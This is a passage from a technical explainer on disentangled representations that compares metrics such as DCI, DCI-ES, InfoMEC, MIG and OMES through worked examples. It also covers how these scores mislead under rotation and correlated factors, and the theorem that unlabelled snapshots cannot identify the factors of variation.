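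Choosing the largest entry first can give a poor pairing. Suppose z₁ has R² values of 0.50 with x and 0.45 with y, while z₂ has 0.45 with x and 0.05 with y. Choosing the largest entry pairs z₁ with x, which leaves z₂ with y, for an average of 0.275. Pairing z₁ with y and z₂ with x gives an average of 0.45. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all. With ten dimensions and ten factors, there are more than 3.6 million.

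The matched score suits the identifiability definition because both allow the factors to appear in any order. A dimension equal to −x has an R² of 1 with x, so reversing or rescaling a factor does not lower the score, but a nonlinear change does. If y is spread evenly from −1 to 1, a dimension equal to y³ has an R² of only 0.84 with y, although y³ determines y exactly. Some researchers therefore fit a curve instead of a line, or compare ranks. Extra dimensions do not lower the score, so the doubled code still gets 1 if colour is stored as a plain number. The mean correlation coefficient, common in research on identifiability, works in the same way but uses absolute correlations instead of R².

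### Three scores from one table of importances

Eastwood and Williams measure their three properties with the DCI scores: disentanglement (modularity), completeness (compactness) and informativeness. DCI reports the scores separately, so readers can see a weakness in any one of them.

Scoring starts with training a separate model to predict each factor from the whole code, then measures how much each prediction relies on each latent dimension. Eastwood and Williams use two kinds of model. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and a dimension's importance is the size of its weight. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a dimension's importance is the share of splits that use it. Both produce a table in which Rⱼₖ is the importance of dimension j for factor k.

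For disentanglement, each row of the table becomes a set of proportions, Pⱼₖ = Rⱼₖ / (sum of row j). The score for the dimension is one minus the entropy of those proportions:

Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ Pⱼₖ log_K Pⱼₖ.

With logarithms to base K, the largest possible entropy is 1. A dimension that matters for only one factor therefore scores 1, and a dimension that matters equally for all factors scores 0. The overall score is a weighted average, D = Σⱼ ρⱼDⱼ, where ρⱼ is the dimension's share of all the importance in the table. A dimension that no prediction uses has no weight.

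For completeness, each column becomes a set of proportions, Qⱼₖ = Rⱼₖ / (sum of column k), and the base is the number of latent dimensions:

Cₖ = 1 + Σⱼ Qⱼₖ log_L Qⱼₖ.

The overall score C is the plain average over factors. Informativeness is the prediction error, so in the original version lower is better.

Consider three latent dimensions and two factors, with these importances:

| Latent dimension | Importance for x | Importance for y | Row total |
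|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| z₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Column total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

**Disentanglement.** Each row already adds up to 1, so the proportions are the importances themselves. There are two factors, so the logarithms have base 2.

- For z₁, the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469, so D₁ = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531.
- For z₂, the same two numbers appear in the opposite order, so D₂ = 0.531.
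- For z₃, the entropy is −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1, so D₃ = 0.
- Each dimension has a third of the total importance, so D = (0.531 + 0.531 + 0)/3 = 0.354.

**Completeness.** Each column adds up to 1.5, and there are three dimensions, so the logarithms have base 3.

- For x, the proportions are 0.9/1.5 = 0.600, 0.1/1.5 = 0.067 and 0.5/1.5 = 0.333.
- Their entropy is −0.600 log₃ 0.600 − 0.067 log₃ 0.067 − 0.333 log₃ 0.333 = 0.279 + 0.164 + 0.333 = 0.777, allowing for rounding.
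- This gives a completeness for x of 1 − 0.777 = 0.223.
- The column for y contains the same numbers in a different order, so its completeness is also 0.223, and C = 0.223.

The code therefore scores about 0.35 for disentanglement and 0.22 for completeness. Without z₃, both scores would be 0.53. This mixed dimension lowers disentanglement because it encodes two factors, and it lowers completeness more because it spreads each factor over an additional dimension.

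The third score, informativeness, can't be computed from this table, because a model that predicts x and y almost perfectly could have the same importances as one with large errors. The importances also depend on the kind of model. In Eastwood and Williams's test on teapot images, the same VAE code got a disentanglement score of 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with a random forest.

### A perfect code, rotated

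Rotating a perfect code shows most clearly how disentanglement and informativeness can come apart. Let x and y be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and start from the code (x, y). Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

z₁ = (x + y)/√2 and z₂ = (y − x)/√2.

A linear model can still recover both factors exactly:

x = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and y = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

All four weights have the same size, 1/√2 or about 0.71. Every row of the importance table therefore has proportions (0.5, 0.5) and an entropy of 1, so disentanglement is 0. The columns have the same proportions, so completeness is 0 too. But informativeness is the best possible, because the prediction error is 0.

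Disentanglement and informativeness use different outputs of the same regression, so rotating the latent space can change one score without changing the other. Informativeness depends on the fitted model's prediction errors. A linear model can undo a rotation by changing its weights, so these errors stay the same. Disentanglement depends on how the weights are spread across the latent dimensions, which a rotation changes.

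Disentanglement measures how well the factors line up with the code's axes. Rotating the code by 10 degrees lowers the score from 1 to about 0.39, and rotating it by 45 degrees lowers it to 0. At 90 degrees the score is 1 again, because z₁ equals y and z₂ equals −x. Linear informativeness is perfect at every angle.

MIG, SAP and Modularity also fall to 0 at 45 degrees if x and y have the same symmetric distribution. Matched R² falls only to 0.5, because each dimension still explains half the variance of each factor.

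The opposite case is a code that separates the factors well but loses information about them. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (*DCI-ES*, 2022) tested both cases on MPI3D, about a million photographs of a robotic arm with seven recorded factors. They made one code by adding noise to the recorded factor values and another by mixing the values linearly. With neural networks as predictors, the noisy code scored 0.97 for disentanglement and 0.89 for informativeness (here rescaled so that 1 is best). The mixed code scored 0.13 for disentanglement and 1.0 for informativeness.

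For the conjecture, this means that high informativeness alone is not evidence that a code has separated the factors.

### How much work it takes to read a factor

High informativeness also doesn't guarantee a good code, because a powerful enough model could predict the factors well from the image's pixels, which contain all the information in the code. In practice, a good code lets a less powerful model predict them.

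DCI-ES adds two scores to DCI, explicitness (E) and size (S). Here explicitness means how easily a model can use the information in a code, separately from how much information there is. To measure it, a researcher trains a series of probes, meaning models that predict a factor from the code, with steadily greater capacity. For a random forest, capacity can be the maximum depth of the trees. Plotting prediction error against capacity gives a curve, and explicitness depends on the area A between this curve and the lowest error that it reaches:

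E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)].

Here κ_min and κ_max are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_base is the error from always making an uninformed guess, and ℓ_best is the lowest error any probe of this kind could achieve. The overall score is the average over factors.

Suppose capacity runs from 1 to 5, guessing gives an error of 1, and the lowest possible error is 0. The denominator is then ½ × 4 × 1 = 2.

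- If the errors are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, even the smallest probe is enough, so A = 0 and E = 1.
- If they are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, then A = 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 and E = 0.85.
- If they are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0, the error falls in a straight line, so A = 2 and E = 0.
- If they are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, only the largest probe works, so A = 3.5 and E = −0.75.

A code of all zeros would get E = 1, because larger probes don't improve on the smallest one. An explicitness score therefore means little without an informativeness score.

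The size score is S = K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of latent dimensions. It is useful alongside explicitness because larger codes tend to be easier to read. On the robotic-arm photographs, an autoencoder with 10 dimensions scored 0.99 for informativeness and 0.72 for explicitness. One with 500 dimensions scored 1.0 and 0.93, but its size score was 0.01.

Explicitness also depends on the probe. The linearly mixed code scored 1.0 with neural networks, the smallest of which was a linear model. It scored 0.72 with random forests, whose trees need many splits to undo a mixture. Researchers also have no agreed measure of capacity for neural networks.

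Eastwood and colleagues compared 30 learned codes on 14 tasks and found a correlation of 0.96 between explicitness and the performance of linear models. However, they derived all 14 tasks directly from the recorded factors, so the score and the tasks tested nearly the same ability. The result supports using explicitness to measure how easily a model can extract the factors, but it provides little evidence about natural tasks.

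The scores are also connected to identifiability. If a code has as many dimensions as there are factors, all variables have the same scale, and a linear model gives perfect disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, then the code must equal the factors up to order and sign. With a non-linear model, perfect scores can guarantee a looser form of identifiability, provided that a dimension gets zero importance only when the model ignores it. If a code has perfect informativeness and explicitness, and the smallest probe is linear, the code matches the factors only up to an invertible linear mixture, as the rotated code does.

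### InfoMEC

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed InfoMEC, which has separate scores for modularity (InfoM), explicitness (InfoE) and compactness (InfoC). For the first and last, they build a table of normalised mutual information, Nⱼₖ = I(zⱼ; vₖ)/H(vₖ), after removing inactive dimensions. InfoM asks what share of each dimension's total belongs to its main factor:

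InfoM = [average over j of (maxₖ Nⱼₖ / Σₖ Nⱼₖ) − 1/K] / (1 − 1/K).

Subtracting 1/K and rescaling sets the score to 0 for a code whose dimensions are equally informative about every factor. InfoC does the same for factors:

InfoC = [average over k of (maxⱼ Nⱼₖ / Σⱼ Nⱼₖ) − 1/L] / (1 − 1/L).

If the numbers in the DCI example were values of N, the main shares for the three dimensions would be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Their average is 0.767, so InfoM would be (0.767 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.53, compared with 0.35 for DCI disentanglement. InfoC would be (0.6 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.40, compared with 0.22 for completeness. The two methods score the same table noticeably differently, even though both run from 0 to 1 and aim to measure the same properties.

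InfoE measures how much a linear model reduces the uncertainty about each factor when it can use the whole code:

InfoE = (1/K) Σₖ [H_lin(vₖ) − H_lin(vₖ|z)] / H_lin(vₖ),

where H_lin is the uncertainty left by the best linear model, first without the code and then with it. For continuous factors, each term is simply R². Despite its name, InfoE is closer to linear informativeness than to explicitness in DCI-ES, because it uses one level of capacity instead of a whole curve.

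InfoMEC's InfoM and InfoC don't require training a predictor, so they avoid choices such as tree depth. For continuous codes, Hsu and colleagues replace bins with an estimate based on the distances between neighbouring data points. They found this estimate much less sensitive to its settings than binning is.

In their results, an ordinary autoencoder trained on Shapes3D resembles the rotated code. It scored 0.98 for InfoE but only 0.41 for InfoM, so a linear model could read the factors almost perfectly even though the dimensions mixed them. Their own method, which restricts each dimension to a small set of values, scored 0.99 for InfoE and 0.95 for InfoM, so it also largely separated the factors.

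Researchers have not settled on one metric for disentanglement. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) argues for another, partly because predictor-based scores can overfit small samples and make a code look more explicit than it is.

In the table, "labelled images" means a sample of images with their recorded factor values. Higher is better unless the table says otherwise.

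| Score | Property | What it needs to know | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Modularity, loosely | Pairs of images that share a factor, and which factor it is | 1/K by guessing, up to 1 |
| FactorVAE | Modularity | Batches of images with one factor fixed, and which factor it is | 1/K by guessing, up to 1 |
| MIG | Compactness | Labelled images and an estimate of mutual information | 0 to 1 |
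| Modularity | Modularity | Labelled images and an estimate of mutual information | 0 to 1 |
| SAP | Compactness, mostly linear | Labelled images | 0 to 1 |
| Matched R² | One-to-one linear match | Labelled images with numerical factors | 0 to 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | Modularity | Labelled images and a predictor that gives importances | 0 to 1 |
| DCI completeness | Compactness | Labelled images and a predictor that gives importances | 0 to 1 |
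| DCI informativeness | Informativeness | Labelled images and a predictor | An error: 0 is best, with no fixed upper limit |
| DCI-ES explicitness | Ease of reading the factors | Labelled images, probes of increasing capacity and a measure of capacity | −1 to 1 |
| DCI-ES size | Length of the code | Number of factors and latent dimensions | Above 0, up to K; 1 means equal numbers |
| InfoM | Modularity | Labelled images and an estimate of mutual information | 0 to 1 |
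| InfoE | Linear informativeness | Labelled images and a linear predictor | 0 to 1 |
| InfoC | Compactness | Labelled images and an estimate of mutual information | 0 to 1 |

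## When the scores mislead

Different metrics can rank the same codes differently, even when each is computed correctly. Even when the scores are consistent, they can all be too low because the factors vary together, or too high because the code has many unused dimensions.

### Scores that disagree

Locatello and colleagues scored thousands of trained VAEs on eight datasets and checked whether different scores ranked the models in the same order. The rankings correlated strongly on dSprites and two of its variants, one with coloured shapes and one with backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*, for every score except Modularity and, to some extent, the Interventional Robustness Score. The correlations were mild on the other five datasets.

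The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, which are computed in similar ways, agreed closely. MIG also agreed closely with DCI disentanglement, even though MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity. This is probably because few trained VAEs have one property without the other. Locatello and colleagues found that their models tended either to store one factor per dimension or to mix the factors thoroughly, and the two scores agree in both cases. They would differ on a code like (x, x², y, c), but VAEs seldom learn one. A strong correlation between two scores is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

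Disentanglement scores disagree enough to change which model a researcher would pick. Locatello and colleagues chose training settings by one score, retrained with a new random seed on the same dataset, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The retrained model did at least as well 81.9% of the time on the same score and 62.1% of the time on a different one, when guessing would give about half. MIG and DCI disentanglement also give opposite rankings for two Shapes3D models whose decoded pictures looked about equally well separated. The first model scored 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, while the second scored 0.33 and 0.94.

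Part of the disagreement comes from the formulas and part from the table of numbers that goes into them. When Locatello and colleagues put the same table into every formula, the three compactness scores (MIG, SAP and DCI completeness) agreed strongly with one another and less with DCI disentanglement. But the same model appeared to mix object colour with object size when the table was estimated with decision trees, and viewing angle with wall colour when it was estimated with mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally with both tables.

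*Measuring Disentanglement* repeated the ranking test with 36 β-VAEs on each of two datasets, Cars3D and SmallNORB, varying the penalty and the code length. Many correlations were weak and some were negative, even between scores designed for the same property.

### Codes built to fool a score

Nobody knows exactly how a trained model has arranged its factors, so these comparisons can't show which score is right. Hand-built codes can. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give this one for FactorVAE, with three independent Gaussian factors of equal variance:

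z₁ = 0.5v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.5v₃
z₂ = 0.4v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 0.5v₃
z₃ = 0.4v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.6v₃

Every dimension mixes all three factors, yet the code scores 1. Fixing v₁ leaves z₁ with 62% of its usual variance and the other two dimensions with about 76%, so z₁ gets the vote for v₁. For the same reason, z₂ gets the vote for v₂ and z₃ for v₃. The vote records which dimension varies least, but not how much less it varies. BetaVAE has the same weakness. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, it gave a perfect score to a code in which every dimension was an equal blend of two factors.

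DCI disentanglement can err in the other direction. Suppose a code has 11 dimensions for 11 factors, and each dimension has an importance of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider this code well separated, but it scores only 0.60. If each dimension's remaining 0.2 went to a single other factor, the score would rise to 0.79, because concentrating the importance lowers the entropy. Someone who considers a substantial second factor worse than ten faint traces would want the first code to score higher.

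Like MIG-sup, their proposed fix, 3CharM, first measures how much more informative each dimension is about its top factor than about the next one. For each factor, it takes the largest of these gaps among the dimensions that mainly represent that factor, then adds the results across factors and divides by the factors' total entropy. The packed code (32x + y, c) scores zero for x and y, because its first number is equally informative about both. The doubled code (x, x², y, c) gets the maximum score. 3CharM requires only that some subset of the dimensions be disentangled, so it is a reasonable choice for anyone who doesn't care about duplicates.

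*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) also tests metrics on constructed codes. A rotated code scored 0.96 on BetaVAE but 0.34 on FactorVAE and 0.17 on MIG. Another code, which fails the paper's definition of modularity, scored 1.00 on BetaVAE, MIG and DCI disentanglement but 0.00 on FactorVAE. The same code scored between 0.05 and 0.74 on the paper's five replacement measures of modularity, so their scales also differ considerably.

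### Bananas are mostly yellow

Most scores assume that the factors are independent. Suppose half the fruit in a dataset are bananas and half are strawberries. Nine in ten bananas are yellow and the rest red, while nine in ten strawberries are red and the rest yellow. A code with one dimension for shape and one for colour is ideal. But shape carries 0.53 bits of information about colour, so the shape dimension does too.

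This lowers several scores even though the encoder produces a perfect code. The best dimension for shape carries 1 bit about it and the second-best carries 0.53 bits, so the gap is 0.47. Colour has the same gap, so MIG is also 0.47. Modularity is 0.72 and InfoM is 0.31.

Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation*, a version of the paper also titled *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, allow for such dependence. Their condition for modularity, mentioned earlier, is that once we know some factor vᵢ, the others say nothing more about zⱼ:

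I(zⱼ; all other factors | vᵢ) = 0.

Compactness requires the reverse, that once we know zⱼ, the rest of the code adds no information about vᵢ. The shape dimension passes both tests because all its information about colour comes through shape.

The modularity measure compares two models' predictions of a code dimension zⱼ, one made from a single factor vᵢ and the other from all the factors. If the predictions are nearly the same, the other factors aren't contributing. The difference is divided by the error from trying to predict random noise, so that the score runs from 0 to 1, and dimensions that the factors hardly predict get less weight. The compactness measure compares predictions of vᵢ from zⱼ alone with predictions from the whole code.

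In their main test, each of three dimensions stores the cosine of one factor, and a fourth contains noise. In one version the three factors are independent, and in the other the third is the average of the first two. The code relates to the factors in exactly the same way in both, so a good score should not change:

| Score | Independent factors | Dependent factors |
|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.99 | 0.10 |
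| New modularity measure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MIG | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| SAP | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| DCI completeness | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| New compactness measure | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They also trained a VAE on handwritten digits whose colours depended on the digit, using labels to assign each factor its own dimension. Linear classifiers given only the matching dimension identified the digit 99% of the time and the two colours every time, but the older compactness scores were far below their maximum.

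The conditional measures still depend on the models that make the predictions, and they don't help when two factors are perfectly correlated in the data. If every banana were yellow and every strawberry red, no score could distinguish a dimension that stored only colour from a perfect shape dimension. The data would have to include some exceptions, such as red bananas.

### What VAEs learn from correlated data

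Correlation also changes the codes themselves. For example, tall people tend to have long feet. A standard VAE's reference distribution has independent dimensions, so if the model gave height and foot length one dimension each, it would generate too many tall people with short feet. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that, under some smoothness assumptions, a model of this kind can match correlated data perfectly only if its code mixes the factors.

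To find out how much this matters in practice, they sampled images from Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D so that a chosen pair of factors rose and fell together, and trained 4,260 models in all. In Shapes3D they linked object size to viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, the models typically used one dimension for the shared trend and another for departures from it. Träuble and colleagues measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors within the code, with higher numbers meaning more mixing:

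| Correlation between size and angle | Size and angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weakest | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was much smaller in dSprites and MPI3D. At the strongest correlation, the linked pair scored 0.17 and 0.20 respectively, compared with medians of 0.13 and 0.16.

The usual scores, computed over all the factors, did not show that models were mixing correlated factors. Of 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated Shapes3D images, even the one with the best DCI score mixed size with angle. One badly separated pair has little effect on an average over many good ones, so it helps to examine separately any pair that may be correlated.

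If one of the linked factors were a protected attribute such as sex, the mixing would make predictions of the other less fair, and this effect grew with the correlation. But a model with a mixed code could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never appeared in training, so mixing does not always make a code brittle.

Träuble and colleagues undid much of the mixing with 100 labelled images. They used these to fit a linear model that recovered size and angle from the two mixed dimensions, and the mixing score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. This method fails when the mixture spreads over more than two dimensions, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. Training on pairs of images that differed in just one factor worked better, and often gave a perfect DCI score however strong the correlation was.

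### Longer codes and different predictors

DCI scores from codes of different lengths may not be comparable. Completeness uses logarithms to base L, the number of latent dimensions, so adding unused ones raises the score of a factor spread evenly over two dimensions. Its completeness is 1 − log_L 2, which is 0.50 for a code with four dimensions, 0.70 with ten and 0.85 with a hundred.

DCI disentanglement has a similar problem with the number of factors. A dimension split equally between two factors scores 0.57 on dSprites, which has five factors, and 0.64 on MPI3D, which has seven.

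DCI scores also depend on the predictor. For the code in *Measuring Disentanglement* that stored every factor four times, completeness was 0.4 with a random forest, because the trees used all the copies. With the lasso it was 1.0, as happens when the penalty pushes all the weight onto one copy. The lasso also gave disentanglement and completeness scores above 0.3 to codes made of noise, because it still learned some weights and a few happened to be larger than the rest. A fair comparison therefore keeps the predictor, the list of factors and the code length fixed, and also reports informativeness, which would expose the noise codes.

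Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, designed the OMES score to avoid predictors altogether. It uses pairs of images that differ in one known factor, and discards any dimension that hardly varies. For dimension h and factor j, it then computes

S_hj = 1 − |correlation between z_h in the first images and z_h in the second|,

using only the pairs in which factor j changes. If the dimension ignores that factor, the two images in each pair get the same value, the correlation is 1 and S is 0. If the dimension stores only that factor, the two values are roughly unrelated and S is close to 1. Since the formula compares a dimension with itself, storing y³ instead of y does no harm.

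A perfect code gives a table with a single 1 in each row and column. OMES measures how far the actual rows are from that ideal (modularity) and how far the columns are (compactness), then combines the two with adjustable weights. For the mixed code (x + y, x − y, c), with x and y equally variable, the first two rows are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Their entries differ from those of (1, 0, 0) by a third on average, so x and y each score 0.67, while c scores 1. If each factor keeps its best match, one of two options Dapueto and colleagues offer, the overall score is 0.78. That seems high for a code that completely mixes two of its three factors.

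OMES solves only part of the length problem. It ignores empty dimensions but averages over the active ones, so a factor stored twice scores higher for compactness in a code with more active dimensions (0.75 with four, 0.90 with ten). OMES can also underrate a dimension that stores a factor with few values. If a dimension perfectly stores the three dSprites shapes as 0, 1 and 2, and the two images in each pair always show different shapes, the correlation between its values for the two images is −0.5. Its S is then only 0.5.

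OMES ranked the codes of 5,400 existing models much as MIG and DCI did. Its main practical advantages are that it gives a separate result for each factor and has no predictor to tune.

### Who wrote the answer key?

All of these scores compare a code with factors that somebody chose. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that a rectangle can be described by its length and width, but also by its diagonal and width. They choose length and width, so a code that stores the diagonal counts as mixing two factors. But shops sell televisions by the diagonal, so sorting screens by advertised size takes only one number from that code, instead of the two needed from a code that stores length and width separately.

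A high score therefore shows that a code matches the factors the dataset's makers chose. It doesn't show that natural tasks depend on the same factors, which the conjecture claims separately. dSprites includes position and orientation as factors because the program that drew the shapes needed those settings, not because anyone had studied what people do with pictures.

The dSprites dataset is a good test of whether learners can find factors, but it doesn't show whether natural tasks depend on those factors. The standard defence of using known factors is that they provide a controlled test of the method. Without them, nobody could tell that an encoder had failed, and there is little reason to trust an encoder with photographs if it can't find the position of a white square on a black background.

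This difficulty becomes a practical problem with real images. In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn disentangled representations of plankton, yeast and human cells, but the images had no factor labels. They trained models on a version of dSprites with added colours and textures, fine-tuned them on the microscope images, and then recomputed DCI, MIG and OMES on the synthetic images. Those scores can show whether the models still separate the synthetic factors after fine-tuning, but not whether texture, colour, shape and size are the right factors for cells.

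For one plankton dataset, they also compared the code with measurements of the real images. The size dimension correlated with the organism's area at −0.91, and the colour dimension correlated with its average redness at −0.72. The shape dimension correlated more weakly with solidity, which measures how few dents an outline has. These correlations are better evidence than the scores because the measurements come from the plankton themselves, although people also decided that area and redness were worth measuring.

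## Why passive data cannot fix the factors

Suppose a camera takes separate snapshots of the coloured square, with no labels, no time order and no record of what moved it. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that such snapshots cannot determine the factors, no matter how many a learner trains on. The learner also needs either an assumption about how the factors produce images or data with more structure than separate snapshots.

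### Two worlds with the same pictures

The theorem concerns two or more continuous, independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), whose density is p(z) = p(z₁)…p(z_d). It establishes that there are infinitely many reversible functions f with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every component of f(z) depends on every factor. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, except perhaps on a set of probability zero.

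Two worlds can produce the same images equally often from different factors. In one, the factors z produce the image g(z). In the other, the factors ẑ = f(z) have the same distribution as z and produce the image g(f⁻¹(ẑ)). A code that separates the factors in z mixes those in ẑ completely, and vice versa. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even infinite data would not help.

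This argument goes further than the earlier one about scrambling an autoencoder's code. An arbitrary scramble usually makes the latent dimensions dependent, so a penalty on dependence could detect it. But the components of f(z) are exactly as independent as the original factors, so no such penalty can detect f.

### Rotating two Gaussian factors

The simplest case has two independent factors, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

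u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Both u₁ and u₂ have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂), but raising z₁ by 1 raises both u₁ and u₂ by about 0.71. The change from z to u is a 45-degree rotation with a reflection, and any other angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees would also mix the factors.

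Statisticians have long known about this problem, and they can solve it for linear mixtures. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that non-Gaussian factors make this possible. For example, if x and y are uniform, their possible values fill a square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. At the diamond's left and right corners, an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to be near zero, so the rotated coordinates are not independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to recover independent sources from linear mixtures, up to order and scale, as long as at most one source is Gaussian.

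### Uniform factors

Non-Gaussian factors no longer help once the mixing can be nonlinear. The proof by Locatello and colleagues reduces every case to the Gaussian one:

1. Replace each factor value by its cumulative probability, the share of cases with a lower value. The results are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution, which turns each uniform number into a standard Gaussian one.
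3. Rotate the result, using a matrix A with no zero entries so that every factor enters every output.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

If F is the transformation in step 1 and Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution, the steps combine to give f(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(A Φ⁻¹(F(z)))). Only step 3 mixes the factors, and it leaves a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged. Infinitely many matrices A are suitable, so there are infinitely many functions f.

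Suppose x and y are uniform between 0 and 1, and the square is at (0.8, 0.5). Step 1 changes nothing. Step 2 gives about (0.84, 0), the 45-degree turn gives (0.60, 0.60), and undoing step 2 gives (0.72, 0.72). If the square moves up to (0.8, 0.8), the same steps give (0.88, 0.50), so a purely vertical move changes both numbers. But over all positions the new numbers are independent and uniform, so their distribution has no diamond shape to reveal the mixing.

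The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes continuous factors, but the problem is at least as easy to see on a finite grid. If all 216 states of the wrapping grid are equally common, any reshuffling of the states leaves their distribution unchanged.

### The 1999 result

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, had already shown that ICA has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, credit that paper with two ways of constructing false solutions. One is to apply a transformation that, like f, mixes the factors but preserves their distribution.

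The other, the Darmois construction, is even simpler. Given two observed numbers a and b, it keeps a as the first "factor" and uses as the second the share of cases with the same a in which b is lower. That share is uniformly distributed whatever a is, so the two factors are independent. By this standard, the brightness of a single pixel could count as an independent factor. The main novelty of the 2019 theorem was an explicit construction in which every new factor depends on every old one.

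The accepted view is still that independence and a deterministic mixing function are not enough for any meaningful guarantee. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) calls this well known.

### Twelve thousand models

The theorem allows that real training methods might happen to find the right code. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. Each adds a different penalty or schedule meant to encourage separation. They used seven datasets, including dSprites, Shapes3D and three altered versions of dSprites. With six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each method and dataset, they trained 12,600 models in total. All had ten latent dimensions and the same network architecture, so differences in architecture could not explain the results.

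The choice of training objective mattered less than researchers had hoped, explaining on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets things like the network's starting weights. Because of the seed, a run with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than a run with a good one.

As intended, stronger penalties generally reduced the dependence among dimensions of the noisy code that the encoder samples during training. But dependence among the encoder's means, which make up the final code, generally increased. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation among the means directly, was the exception.

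Unreliable training would matter less if users could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the value of the training objective, but found no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing settings on one labelled dataset and reusing them on another. When both the dataset and the score changed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 54.9% of trials. When only the dataset changed, this rose to just 59.3%. Even with good settings, a user can't tell which seed will work on the new data.

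*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) proposes a selection method based on stability, which compares trained models with one another instead of with labels. The method can work only if training already tends to favour separated codes.

Some of the 12,600 models did separate the factors well. The theorem alone gives no reason to expect this, because very few of the codes that fit the images equally well separate the factors. Something about VAE training must favour the codes that do, at least on these datasets.

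### Why VAEs favour some axes

A VAE encoder normally outputs one variance per latent dimension, so the noise it adds to one dimension is independent of the noise in the others. Researchers adopted this design because it takes little compute, but it also biases training towards some rotations of the code over others.

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, shows this most clearly for linear decoders. Suppose an image is 3z₁ times one pattern of pixels plus z₂ times another. The patterns don't overlap, each has length 1, and the pixel noise has variance σ² = 1. If W is the matrix whose columns are the effects of the latent dimensions on the image, the ideal covariance of the encoder's noise is

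Σ = (I + WᵀW/σ²)⁻¹.

For the separated code, WᵀW has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ideal noise variances are 0.1 and 0.5, with no covariance, and the encoder can match them exactly. For the code rotated by 45 degrees, WᵀW has 5s on its diagonal and 4s elsewhere. The ideal variances are both 0.3, with a covariance of −0.2 that the encoder can't produce. Both decoders generate the same distribution of images, but the training objective is lower for the rotated code by ½ ln(36/20), or about 0.29, so training favours the separated code.

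The advantage disappears if both patterns have the same strength, because every rotation then gives a diagonal WᵀW. A more serious problem is that if the true factors have overlapping effects on the image, the VAE will find non-overlapping directions instead of the factors. Allen argues that this is not a failure, because the data contain no trace of the original axes and the directions found are independent components in their own right. That is a reasonable reply if the goal is to describe the data, but it doesn't help someone who needs the original factors for a task.

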